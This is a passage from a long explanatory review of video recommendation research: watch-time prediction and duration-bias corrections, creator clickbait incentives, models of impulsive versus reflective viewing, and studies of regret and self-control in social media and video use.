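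In most comparisons, the full system raised average watch-time gain more than fourfold, but from close to zero and on a measure the researchers had designed themselves. A plainer test is the number of recommended videos that people had abandoned within two seconds, which for one standard model fell by about 7% on the WeChat data and 10% on Kuaishou's. These results come from past logs, and Zheng and colleagues left a live test for later.

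### When the video ends too soon

Both of these methods tend to treat a finished video as a sign of very high interest, whatever its length. Zhao and colleagues noticed a problem with this. In the Kuaishou and WeChat data, people who finished a longer video were more likely to like or forward it than people who finished a shorter one. Finishing a ten-second clip takes little commitment, so it is weaker evidence of interest. (People who finish a longer video have also had more time to press the button, which could account for part of the difference.)

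The researchers propose estimating counterfactual watch time, which is how long a person would have watched if the video had been long enough. Suppose two people finish the same 30-second video. One has had enough, while the other would happily have watched for 90 seconds. The log records 30 seconds for both:

recorded watch time = the smaller of counterfactual watch time and video length

The recorded time equals the counterfactual time when a viewer stops before the end, but it is only a minimum when the viewer finishes the video. This would explain the two peaks at zero and 30 seconds. If the times people want to watch follow a bell curve, everyone who wanted more than 30 seconds is recorded at 30, and everyone who wanted none is recorded at zero. People also replay short videos more often than long ones, which fits this explanation. A recorded time of zero doesn't distinguish mild boredom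 from strong dislike.

The model uses an idea from economics to estimate interest from watch time. In the model, each extra second brings the viewer less reward than the one before, while the demand on the viewer's time and attention stays constant. A rational viewer stops when that demand would outweigh the reward from the next second. Someone who keeps watching must therefore be getting more reward, and the model treats this as a sign of stronger interest. Zhao and colleagues report better recommendations on three datasets and in a live test.

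The model assumes a rational viewer, who stops watching once a video is no longer worth their time. It would therefore treat the person who sat through forty minutes of arguments and regretted it the next morning as having got good value until they stopped. The model also assumes that the reward falls steadily, which is untrue of a video that saves its payoff for the end.

Zhan et al. estimate how long someone will watch, while Zheng et al. and Zhao et al. estimate how much interest the watching implies. All three methods can improve on raw watch time. But because they learn only from watching behaviour, they cannot show whether viewers, on reflection, think the time was well spent.

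### More accurate predictions in 2026

Research published in 2026 has continued to improve predictions of watching. On three public datasets, Liu and colleagues' four-outcome system had an average error 1.9% to 8.5% lower than that of the best of nine earlier methods. They did not test it on live users.

Yang and colleagues keep Kuaishou's existing predictor and multiply its output by a learned correction. Across seven predictors and two datasets, this cut the average error by 4.33%. In three week-long live tests at different stages of the recommendation system, time spent per device rose by 0.649%, 0.235% and 0.199%. Kuaishou then adopted the correction for all its traffic. The published outcomes are time in the app, completion rates and the proportions of long and short views, none of which measures whether users were glad to have stayed longer.

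VK's new model first estimates the chance of a quick skip, then describes the remaining views as a mixture of bell curves. On 282 million views it put 71.9% of pairs in the right order, against 70.7% for direct prediction. The live test lasted a month and a half, with 5% of traffic on the new model and 5% on the old. Halfway through the second month the test ended, after two weeks in which the researchers had swapped the groups and found similar effects. The first month gave these results:

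| Measure | Change with the new model |
|---|---|
| Videos per session | +9.26% |
| Skips within three seconds | −6.23% |
| Views of at least ten seconds | +5.75% |
| Shares | +14.59% |
| Dislikes | −8.34% |
| Likes | +0.10% |
| Total viewing time | −0.03% |

Total viewing time showed no effect, but sessions on VK went from 28.5 videos to 31.2 and dislikes fell. It is hard to know whether watching more videos per session made the experience better or more restless. The fall in dislikes is encouraging, although dislikes are so rare on VK that it reflects the behaviour of very few people. Gulevskaia and colleagues suggest that likes and viewing capture different aspects of preference, and they say that their model does not correct for duration bias.

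Of the 2026 work, a study from YouTube Shorts by Chang and colleagues comes closest to the question of endorsement. It treats watching, finishing, liking, disliking and survey-style answers as imperfect measurements of a video's value to a viewer, which cannot be observed directly. Suppose three people watch a video to the end, then one scrolls on, one presses like and one presses dislike. Their watch times are identical, so the model can distinguish them only by the other signals.

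The model has two parts. The first predicts each behaviour using only the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the circumstances of the session. If a person likes almost everything, for example, this part will predict a like without using any information about how well the video suits them. The second part accounts for what is left over with three numbers, which represent how much the person consumes, how actively they respond and whether that response is positive or negative. The final score uses only the first and third of these numbers, because a strong tendency to respond could mean either delight or annoyance.

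On past data, the new model predicted watch time better than YouTube's existing model, with a typical error of 23.35 instead of 24.47. It was also better at picking out likes, scoring 0.319 against 0.252 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for dislikes rose from 0.0038 to 0.0054, which is still tiny, and the score for finished views fell from 0.690 to 0.672. Chang and colleagues argue that the old model had scored well on finished views because short videos are easy to finish, and they point to the new model's better results on videos longer than a minute.

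In a 14-day live test, a new ranking raised what the researchers call YouTube's primary viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67%, with no significant harm to the other measures the company monitors. The researchers do not define this metric. If it combines likes with long views, the rise shows that the new ranking produced more of the behaviour it was designed to predict. If it comes from asking viewers, the rise would be better evidence of enjoyment, though not necessarily of what viewers think on reflection.

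The researchers also checked that the positive-or-negative number measures what they claim. In three separately trained versions of the model, videos that people liked and videos that drew negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on it. The separation is clear, but the model had learned from this same sort of feedback. The published results don't include the separate outcome needed to test endorsement, such as viewers' answers the next day about whether the time had been well spent.

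### How creators respond

All these corrections treat the supply of videos as fixed, but creators adapt their videos to whatever the platform measures. Some were already shortening or padding their videos when YouTube advised against both in a 2012 post. YouTube also promised in that post to give creators as much information about watch time as they already had about views. This information would help them learn what their audience enjoyed and also which tricks kept people watching.

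A cookery video might open with an impressive cake and promise a secret ingredient. The creator can show a cake that the recipe doesn't make, pad the middle with chat, or hold back the ingredient until the last ten seconds. The misleading opening gets viewers past the first few seconds, when many swipe away. Holding back the ingredient then keeps them watching until the end, which raises both watch time and completion rate.

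Correcting for length should make padding less effective. A padded video is compared with longer videos, which people usually watch for longer, so its extra seconds count for less. The correction doesn't address cliffhangers. If a recipe video delays revealing its secret ingredient, viewers who wait for it stay longer than is usual for a video of that length, and watch-time gain counts the extra time as interest.

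*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study the outcome of this competition. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Viewers benefit from quality and suffer from tricks, and they refuse any video that would leave them worse off than doing something else. In the paper's watch-time example, creators can raise quality by giving people more that is worth watching, and they can use tricks that exploit temptation to make a video "moreish".

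In the model, better videos tend to contain more tricks, because quality gives viewers a reason to put up with them. As an invented example, suppose a plain video is worth 1 point to the viewer, each unit of quality adds a point and each unit of tricks removes one. A creator who supplies 2 units of quality can add 3 units of tricks before viewers refuse to watch, and one who supplies 5 can add 6. If engagement is quality plus tricks, the first video scores 5 and the second scores 11, although both are worth 0 points to the viewer.

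Now suppose the platform picks at random from the videos people are willing to watch. Creators no longer gain from tricks or from quality, so they make plain videos, and each viewer gets 1 point. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in their model, engagement-based ranking can leave people worse off than random recommendations in this way. They also show that, once creators have adapted, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. A platform would struggle to rank by quality, since it can't observe quality directly.

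In the model, making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people watch. Creators invest in quality partly to keep viewers whom the tricks would otherwise put off, so when they use fewer tricks, they may also invest less in quality.

The paper reports the predicted link between quality and tricks in a set of Twitter posts, but does not test it on video. Its model also assumes that viewers can judge a video before watching it, which rules out cases where someone waits ten minutes for a promised secret ingredient and is disappointed. This does happen to real viewers, and the log records the wait as watch time.

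## Why can longer viewing leave a viewer worse off?

A cook who holds back the secret ingredient is wasting the viewer's time on purpose. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when nobody is trying to waste anyone's time. In their mathematical model the platform wants only to make its viewers happy. It can still make them worse off, because it takes longer viewing as proof that they are happier. (The authors thank Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's recommendations when the company switched to watch time, for his feedback.)

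They compare the platform to a party host who kindly refills a bowl of crisps after a guest finishes it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping the host would take the bowl away.

### One viewer, two systems

The model divides the viewer's decisions between two systems. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the video that has just played. System 2 is reflective and weighs the rest of the session against whatever else the viewer could be doing. The names come from psychology, but Kleinberg and colleagues use them only as labels.

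System 2 decides whether to open the app. After each video, there is a probability p that the video appealed to system 1, in which case the viewer goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. There is also a probability q after each video that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further videos in that session are worth nothing to it.

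While system 2 is still interested, a video is worth v on average. By watching it, the viewer always gives up 1, the value of spending the time on something else. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the videos, q their span and v their value.

A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts until system 2 has had enough, and sometimes an overrun, in which only system 1 keeps the viewer watching. In the wanted part, the viewer watches the first video for certain, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted videos is:

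1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

It makes no difference which system is in control during this part, since system 2 would have carried on anyway.

The overrun begins only if the last wanted video appealed to system 1, which has probability p. It reaches a second video with probability p², and its expected length is:

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

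Each wanted video brings a net benefit of v − 1. Each video in the overrun brings a net loss of 1, because the viewer gives up the time and system 2 gets nothing for it. So:

expected net benefit = (v − 1) / (1 − q) − p / (1 − p)

Both formulas match the paper's when the outside value is 1. (One sentence in the paper describes q as the chance that system 2 is done, but by the definition and the formulas it is the chance that system 2 wants more.) The formulas hold only if the viewer opens the app. System 2 can foresee the overrun and keeps the viewer off the app if the expected net benefit is below zero, in which case session length and benefit are both zero.

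### Two ways to lengthen a session

Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.8. The viewer wants five videos on average and gains half a point from each, or 2.5 points in all. If p is 0.5, the overrun averages one video and takes away one point. The table compares this feed with two changes the platform might make.

| Feed | p | q | Wanted videos | Overrun | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
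| Original | 0.5 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| More moreish | 0.7 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| Longer span | 0.5 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 2.33 |

The platform records only session length, so it counts both changes as successes, although one removes nearly all the viewer's benefit. It can also choose the change that is worse for the viewer. If the better videos had raised q only to 0.83, sessions would have averaged 6.9 videos, with a net benefit of 1.9. A platform comparing session lengths would then pick the moreish feed, which averages 7.3 videos.

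As p rises further, sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.714, where they average 7.5 videos and the viewer's net benefit is zero. Beyond that point the viewer stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the viewer with no net benefit. The platform would see sessions grow steadily until the viewer suddenly left. The model also accounts for people who avoid an app for weeks and then spend an entire evening on it.

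The model leaves out profit to show that the mistake can come from treating what viewers do as what they prefer, even without greed. A viewer who installed a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed by their own past behaviour would have the same problem, because the plug-in would also have only behaviour to infer preferences from.

The viewer's abrupt switch from wanting more to having had enough is a simplification. In another version of the model, the viewer's interest fades gradually, and the results are similar. Session length still rises with moreishness for stretches, but it drops each time the viewer decides to leave one video earlier.

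### What the platform can change

A platform can't set p, q or v directly. It chooses videos by features it can observe, such as topic or style, and each choice brings some combination of moreishness, span and value. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach its content manifold. Salads and crisps, for example, lie on different manifolds. A cook who keeps adjusting a salad until people eat more of it will probably make a better salad, but doing the same with crisps may produce crisps that people can't stop eating, even though they later wish they had stopped.

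Many real changes alter several properties together. A funnier video may be both more moreish and more worth watching. As an example, keep q at 0.8 and suppose that v starts at 1.5 and rises by as much as p does:

| p | v | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.55 | 2.05 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.30 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.87 | 2.37 | 11.7 | 0.2 |

Up to a p of about 0.55, longer sessions go with a happier viewer. After that, the overrun grows faster than the videos improve. At 0.80, the viewer watches nine videos instead of five and is no better off than at the start. A platform that checked early on would have correctly found that longer sessions were good for people, but would then have kept lengthening them past the point where this helped.

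Longer sessions can leave the viewer worse off even without an impulsive self. When p is zero, a viewer offered a concise set of cookery lessons with a q of 0.5 and a v of 3 watches two videos and gains 4 points. If the platform instead offers a padded series that covers the same ground with a q of 0.9 and a v of 1.2, the viewer watches ten and gains only 2. The viewer chooses all ten deliberately, because the padded series is what the platform offers and is still better than nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the viewer than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value.

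But they also prove that if none of the available videos is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximising session length gives the viewer close to the greatest possible benefit. Whether watch time is a good target therefore depends on which videos are available. They leave measuring p, q and v on real platforms to later research.

### Autoplay and the next thumbnail

Autoplay starts the next video automatically. In the model, this raises p because system 2 has fewer chances to take over. The effect on the viewer depends on the videos, just as a host who keeps refilling guests' bowls does little harm if the bowls contain salad.

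If YouTube viewers turn autoplay off, they have to pick the next video themselves, which interrupts system 1. But any of the thumbnails they pick from may appeal to system 1 again. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of doing so, a page of ten has a 65% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A longer list gives system 2 better options but makes it less likely that system 2 will do the choosing. The number of suggestions that maximises viewing therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the viewer. Sometimes, though, a longer list can make people choosier, so that they watch less and get more out of it. With autoplay on, the next video starts by itself while other thumbnails remain on display, so either can keep system 1 in control.

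If switching on autoplay greatly increases viewing of celebrity gossip but barely affects science videos, a platform could infer that the gossip is probably more moreish.

### Evidence that separates the two cases

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that would show whether sessions were growing through p or through q, including a survey after the session. By their formulas, among viewers whose sessions ran to ten videos, those with the more moreish feed in the first table wanted 6.6 of the ten on average, and those with the longer-span feed wanted 8.6. At 1.5 points per wanted video, minus 10 points for the time, the first group ends up 0.1 points worse off on average and the second 2.9 points better off. Even a noisy survey could detect that gap, provided viewers use system 2 to answer it.

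The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. The difference is an estimate of the overrun. Reducing the overrun would be a poor target by itself, since a platform with no viewers would have no overrun.

How often people visit is useful evidence too. On the original feed, the wanted videos are worth 7.5 points in total and a session takes as long as six videos, so people will visit if their time is worth less than 1.25 points per video. The more moreish feed lowers that limit to 1.02, and the longer-span feed raises it to 1.30. Some people with better things to do would therefore stop visiting the more moreish feed, even as those who remained watched for longer. This is a reason to pay attention to whether people return, as YouTube and TikTok say they do. But the model assumes that system 2 decides when to open the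 app, and someone who opens it often without thinking will look satisfied. The model also leaves out the possibility that watching builds such habits, because its viewers never change.

Break reminders offer another test. A viewer who still wants more will keep watching after a reminder, while one kept there only by system 1 will probably leave. Frequent departures right after a break suggest a high p, as does a rise in the number of people asking for breaks.

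Viewers might also correct the recommender by refusing what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a viewer whose system 2 decides whether to start a video and whose system 1 decides how long to stay. Suppose this person watches arguments for ten minutes and cookery for four. A recommender that maximises viewing will prefer arguments unless the viewer starts them less than 40% of the time, which would bring their average below four minutes per recommendation. With each refusal, the viewer gives up some immediate enjoyment for a better feed later. Shirali proves that only viewers who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and that the rest end up with the feed that best serves the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead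 viewers need to look.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring preferences

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) extends the argument to any algorithm that learns from what people do. Such algorithms predict behaviour, while the people who build them usually hope to learn about a state of mind, such as what someone likes. Inversion is the paper's term for working back from behaviour to the state of mind.

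Their example is a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks milk. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and has been limiting it by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that every bag gets eaten and starts ordering large ones. More data would improve its already excellent predictions of what the owner will eat, but it would not reveal that the owner wanted to eat less.

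They compare behavioural data with sonar. A submarine's crew records how long sound takes to come back, but needs physics to turn those times into a picture of the surroundings, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting clicks and viewing times also requires a theory, though it may not seem to, because everyone thinks they know what it means when a person keeps watching.

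The best evidence they offer comes from an audit of Facebook by Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the researchers allowed for how much the content interested the user. Yet when asked, people said they valued both groups' posts equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more slowly, showed no such pattern, and in a laboratory test time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This fits the idea that the feed had learned from people's automatic reactions. The audit studied posts, not watch time, so it supports the general mechanism more than any particular claim about video.

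Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking, which takes little thought, and writing a comment, which usually takes more. If users' clicks and comments point to sharply different preferences, a platform has reason to doubt that the clicks reflect what users want. It could also survey a small sample of users and apply the results to similar people and items. For example, if fifty-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and teenage athletes don't mind it, whoever stocks the pantry can use that rule without asking everyone.

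Adding more objectives to a ranking score does not in itself solve the problem, because a ranker that balances predicted watching, finishing and liking is still balancing predictions of behaviour. Someone has to work out what each behaviour indicates about the viewer. The correction for position bias shows that a partial solution can still be useful. In 2023 the researchers knew of no general formal method that combined psychology and machine learning to interpret behaviour in this way. Chang and colleagues later attempted something close to it with their YouTube Shorts model, though the model relies more on statistical assumptions than on a theory of self-control.

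### Why should the reflective self count as the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the viewer's actual preferences, and system 1 as an obstacle to them. Their model therefore assigns no value to a video watched in the overrun, even if it makes the viewer laugh.

Suppose instead that each of those videos is worth c. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 1.33 videos to the overrun, so the viewer's benefit changes by 1.33 × (c − 1). The viewer loses 1.33 if c is 0, as in the first table, and 0.67 if c is 0.5. The viewer breaks even if c is 1 and gains if it is higher. Idle viewing can therefore be very pleasant and still leave someone worse off, if the alternative was better. After a twelve-hour shift, though, idle viewing may be the best option available.

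The economist Douglas Bernheim argued in 2016 that no economic research shows people liking anything "too much". He says researchers have found that people make mistakes about how to get what they like. Someone who misremembers which fruit is in which of two closed boxes may pick the wrong box, but that doesn't show anything wrong with their taste in fruit. A viewer who taps on a picture of a cake that the video's recipe doesn't make has made the same kind of mistake. A viewer who watches a fifth video of an argument, knowing exactly what it will be like, may not have made any mistake, and an onlooker who disapproves simply has different preferences about how to spend an evening.

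Asking viewers may not settle the matter, since people can be reluctant to admit to idle pleasures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that automatic responses can be better than considered ones in familiar situations, and that nobody can measure true preferences. Bernheim doubts that such preferences exist. He thinks people weigh their experiences only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. On that view, the regret a viewer reports the next morning is another such judgement, and is no closer to a true preference than any other.

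Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that economists who try to correct people's choices are picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends considered preferences without assuming such an agent, by appealing to whether a person's attitudes fit together. Someone who wants to be asleep by eleven but watches arguments they know will keep them up falls short of that standard, whichever self is the true one. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which presents a related model, leaves the question open and uses "enrichment" to mean whatever the viewer genuinely wants to optimise. The mathematics is therefore compatible with several theories of what that is, but anyone building a feed still has to choose one.

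A platform that hides videos of arguments because it thinks the viewer ought to prefer cookery is being paternalistic. But it has to rank some videos first, and ranking by watch time tends to favour system 1 when the two systems disagree. The charge of paternalism is also weaker when people choose the restraint themselves, as the pantry's owner did with the small bags and as viewers do when they switch on break reminders. A platform can respect those choices without deciding which of a viewer's conflicting preferences is the real one.

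*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a test that gives priority to neither the self who plans nor the self who watches. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Someone who decides at breakfast to skip the arguments and then watches them at midnight has chosen both ways, so the test cannot rank the overrun against stopping, and it no longer supports the claim that the moreish feed harms the viewer. If a video in the overrun could be worth anything from 0 to 1.5, the effect of switching to that feed could range from a loss of 1.33 to a gain of 0.67.

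The case for the longer-span feed still holds, because its overrun is as long as the original feed's, so the viewer gains 0.83 whatever the videos in the overrun are worth. The case against padding also holds. When p is zero, the two selves don't conflict, and the viewer who sat through ten padded lessons would have chosen the two concise ones if the platform had offered them. A platform that measures only session length still can't tell whether it has lengthened the part of the session that system 2 wanted or the part that only system 1 wanted.

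## How often do people watch videos they do not endorse?

Session length doesn't show whether people endorse what they watch, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Some compare what people plan to do with what they then do, or test whether people will pay to restrain themselves. Others ask people afterwards whether they regret the time they spent.

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of recommended videos that viewers would reject on reflection, and existing figures depend heavily on what researchers asked and when. Economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of the time a group of American adults spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers in 2020. This is the most careful estimate available, but it covers time spent rather than individual videos.

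### Films that people mean to watch

People planned to watch one thing and watched another long before video feeds adapted to their viewing. In 2006, customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post, each kept an ordered list of films they wanted. On the most popular plan, they paid a flat monthly fee for three discs at a time, with no late fees. They chose each film days or weeks before it arrived, then chose which of the discs at home to watch.

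Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied four months of records from 4,474 of these customers, who rented 101,545 discs. They expected people to put off films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, in favour of films they wanted to watch, such as action films. They paid 145 American volunteers to give films a "should" score and a "want" score, then subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score.

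Customers kept "should" films only slightly longer. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer if it was one standard deviation closer to "should". Near the extremes of the scale, the model predicts that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

The researchers also looked at 11,964 cases in which a customer rented one film just before another. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% of the time when it was less of one. That is about 120 extra reversals among some 6,000 pairs, so most reversals must have had other causes. Milkman and colleagues think they underestimated the effect, because some customers had already watched the first film before the second arrived.

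As customers gained experience, the extra time they held "should" films decreased. The researchers would not expect this if the delays had served customers well, for example by letting them wait for a free evening to watch a demanding documentary.

The main weakness is that nobody asked the customers what they thought of the films. People in another country rated 500 of them, and the researchers used characteristics such as genre and age to extend the scores to more than 17,000. A customer who loved military history may have wanted to watch *Kokoda Frontline* far more than a film about aliens. Still, the records suggest that people rank the same films differently when choosing in advance than when choosing what to watch that night, even if they made the list themselves.

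### How much time would people cut?

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for the same conflict on phones. They define a self-control problem as using more of something today than one would have chosen in advance. In their model, people planning ahead value time on an app at what it is worth to them, but in the moment they choose as if each minute brought an extra reward, called temptation. If temptation is zero, people use the app as much as they planned.

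The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with 1,933 American adults who had Android phones. The economists asked them to install an app that recorded every five seconds which other app was open. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these, including 23 minutes on YouTube.

At the start, participants said whether they had used their phones too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks. About 57% said too much, and on average they would have liked to cut their use by 34%. About 42% said the right amount, and almost nobody said too little.

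Because people can say this without acting on it, the economists gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting their own daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use in the last weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

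The economists also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This suggests that much of the time was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. It does not show that they regretted their usual viewing, since someone can enjoy a video and still prefer the cash.

After the payments stopped, the same people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, in which using an app now increases the desire to use it later. Their model represents the habit as a stock that grows with use and fades with time:

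next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

Here ρ is the share that carries over from one three-week period to the next. The formula shows how the economists get from a measured reduction of 22 minutes to their estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31%. Using an app less weakens the habit, which reduces later use, which weakens the habit further. As a rough illustration, suppose each minute cut eventually leads to a further cut of 0.54 minutes. The total reduction is then 22 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …), or 22 / (1 − 0.54), which is about 48 minutes.

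The 31% is therefore a projection that depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The experiment measured a 16% fall. Both figures could understate how much people wanted in advance to cut their use, because users could often override a limit after a short delay. The limits they set would have cut 53 minutes a day across all apps if applied strictly to their earlier use. But the surveys helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideal, and the economists expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Participants also spent about half of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone.

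Individuals vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It puts the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. But it also cites estimates that a single platform can bring its American users benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, so a person can overuse an app and still be much better off for having it.

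The tracking app did not record what people watched, which is the study's greatest weakness for a question about video. Someone who wanted to spend 20 minutes less on YouTube may have wanted to stop watching arguments but keep watching chess lessons, or to watch a little less of everything. TikTok was not among the six apps, and according to the brief, short video has grown enormously since 2020.

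The sample is less of a concern than it might seem. The economists recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use, so they did not set out to attract people worried about it. Participants were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults overall. When the economists weighted the results to correct for such differences, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose.

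### Paying to stay, and paying for everyone to leave

Some people would rather an app did not exist but still want to be on it while their friends are. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) used experiments with real money at stake to measure how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. As things stood, almost all the users in the sample would have paid for access, according to a summary by Brookings (2026).

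An early summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* gives the average amounts:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users would need to leave while others stayed | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users would make for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The two TikTok figures are compatible because they compare different situations. Users are $59 better off on the app than they would be if they alone left, and they would be another $28 better off if nobody used it. Being the only one to leave is therefore $87 worse for them than having no TikTok at all. An ordinary measure of consumer benefit captures only the $59, so the app appears to benefit its users.

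The paper's early summary reported that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the apps existed. A 2024 version put the shares at 60% and 46%, according to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*. The published paper still finds that the apps benefit users on the standard measure but harm them once it accounts for what people lose by being left out.

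These percentages do not measure how often people watch videos they don't endorse. A student may enjoy every video and still wish TikTok did not exist because friends look at their phones during dinner. Another may regret most of what they watch but need the app to follow conversations. College students may also feel more pressure to join in than other people do, and they had to put a price on a world without TikTok that they had never experienced.

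### Asking people about TikTok

Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 regular TikTok users in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area for *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*. They adapted a Facebook addiction scale, which asks how often people experience six signs of addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and conflict with the rest of their lives. They classified 27% of all the users and 39% of those aged 18 to 24 as "highly likely addicted".

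That label covers a lot of fairly ordinary behaviour. Each answer runs from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), and people reached the threshold if they scored at least 3 on four of the six questions. Someone could therefore qualify without answering 4 or 5 to any question. Only 55% of those who reached the threshold said they considered themselves addicted to TikTok. The researchers also added 78 people who scored below the threshold but said they were addicted.

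The researchers obtained at least 90 days of TikTok viewing history for 107 of these users. The "highly likely addicted" users watched for longer and came back more often during the day. But a program trained to identify them from their behaviour reached an F1 score of only about 0.55 out of 1. A program would get that score if, for example, 55% of the people it flagged belonged to the group and it flagged 55% of the group.

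This result makes sense, because clinicians diagnose addiction by the harm it does rather than the amount a person consumes. A platform would therefore struggle to identify these users from basic viewing data. Addiction rates also don't measure how often people watch videos they do not endorse, since people can regret an evening's viewing without being addicted.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared what people watched on TikTok with how they rated it. In two ten-minute sessions, 68 people used their own For You feeds and rated their engagement and the quality of the content. In one session, the researchers secretly removed a small, random selection of recommended videos, and users' experience quickly got worse. The order and choice of videos evidently mattered to these users, which counts in favour of TikTok's recommender.

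The participants also rated content more highly when topics changed during a session. In Kim and Lee's small experiment, students watched for longer when the suggestions stuck to one category. Variety may therefore make viewers like a session more without making them watch for longer, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two studies used different apps and different people.

A ten-minute study session at a computer is a poor way to detect regret about watching videos, because most participants would still want to be watching at that point, and they knew the researchers were collecting their ratings. The researchers' video-analysis programs could predict with 70% accuracy whether someone would watch more than 10% of a video, but that figure doesn't measure how well they could predict whether the person would be glad to have watched it.

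*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) comes closer to measuring reflective judgement. It combined about 34,000 phone screenshots with a survey in which people rated their agreement with "I feel regret about this phone use session". People regretted reading comments more than messaging or searching, and one participant regretted content they had looked for slightly less than "the random stuff".

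The question was about the whole session, though. If a person watched three recipes they liked and thirty arguments they didn't, a single score cannot show which videos caused the regret. Kuaishou's questionnaire covers individual videos, but viewers only receive it while the videos are playing. To measure endorsement directly, researchers would need to ask viewers about individual videos after the session.

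### What people click on and what they ask for

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared clicking with considered choice for news posts in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then asked participants to divide ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

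The 20 people in the final sample reacted to low-quality news about as much as to high-quality news, but gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts. In a later interview, they arranged posts for an invented user whose values they had described. Their arrangements were less similar to a ranking by engagement than random orderings were.

The sample cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people without one. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had a gap, but the test was easy to meet. A person had a gap if they engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that kind of content no more than one coin. With ten coins to divide among eight posts, someone who liked a single low-quality post and then spread the coins evenly could have qualified.

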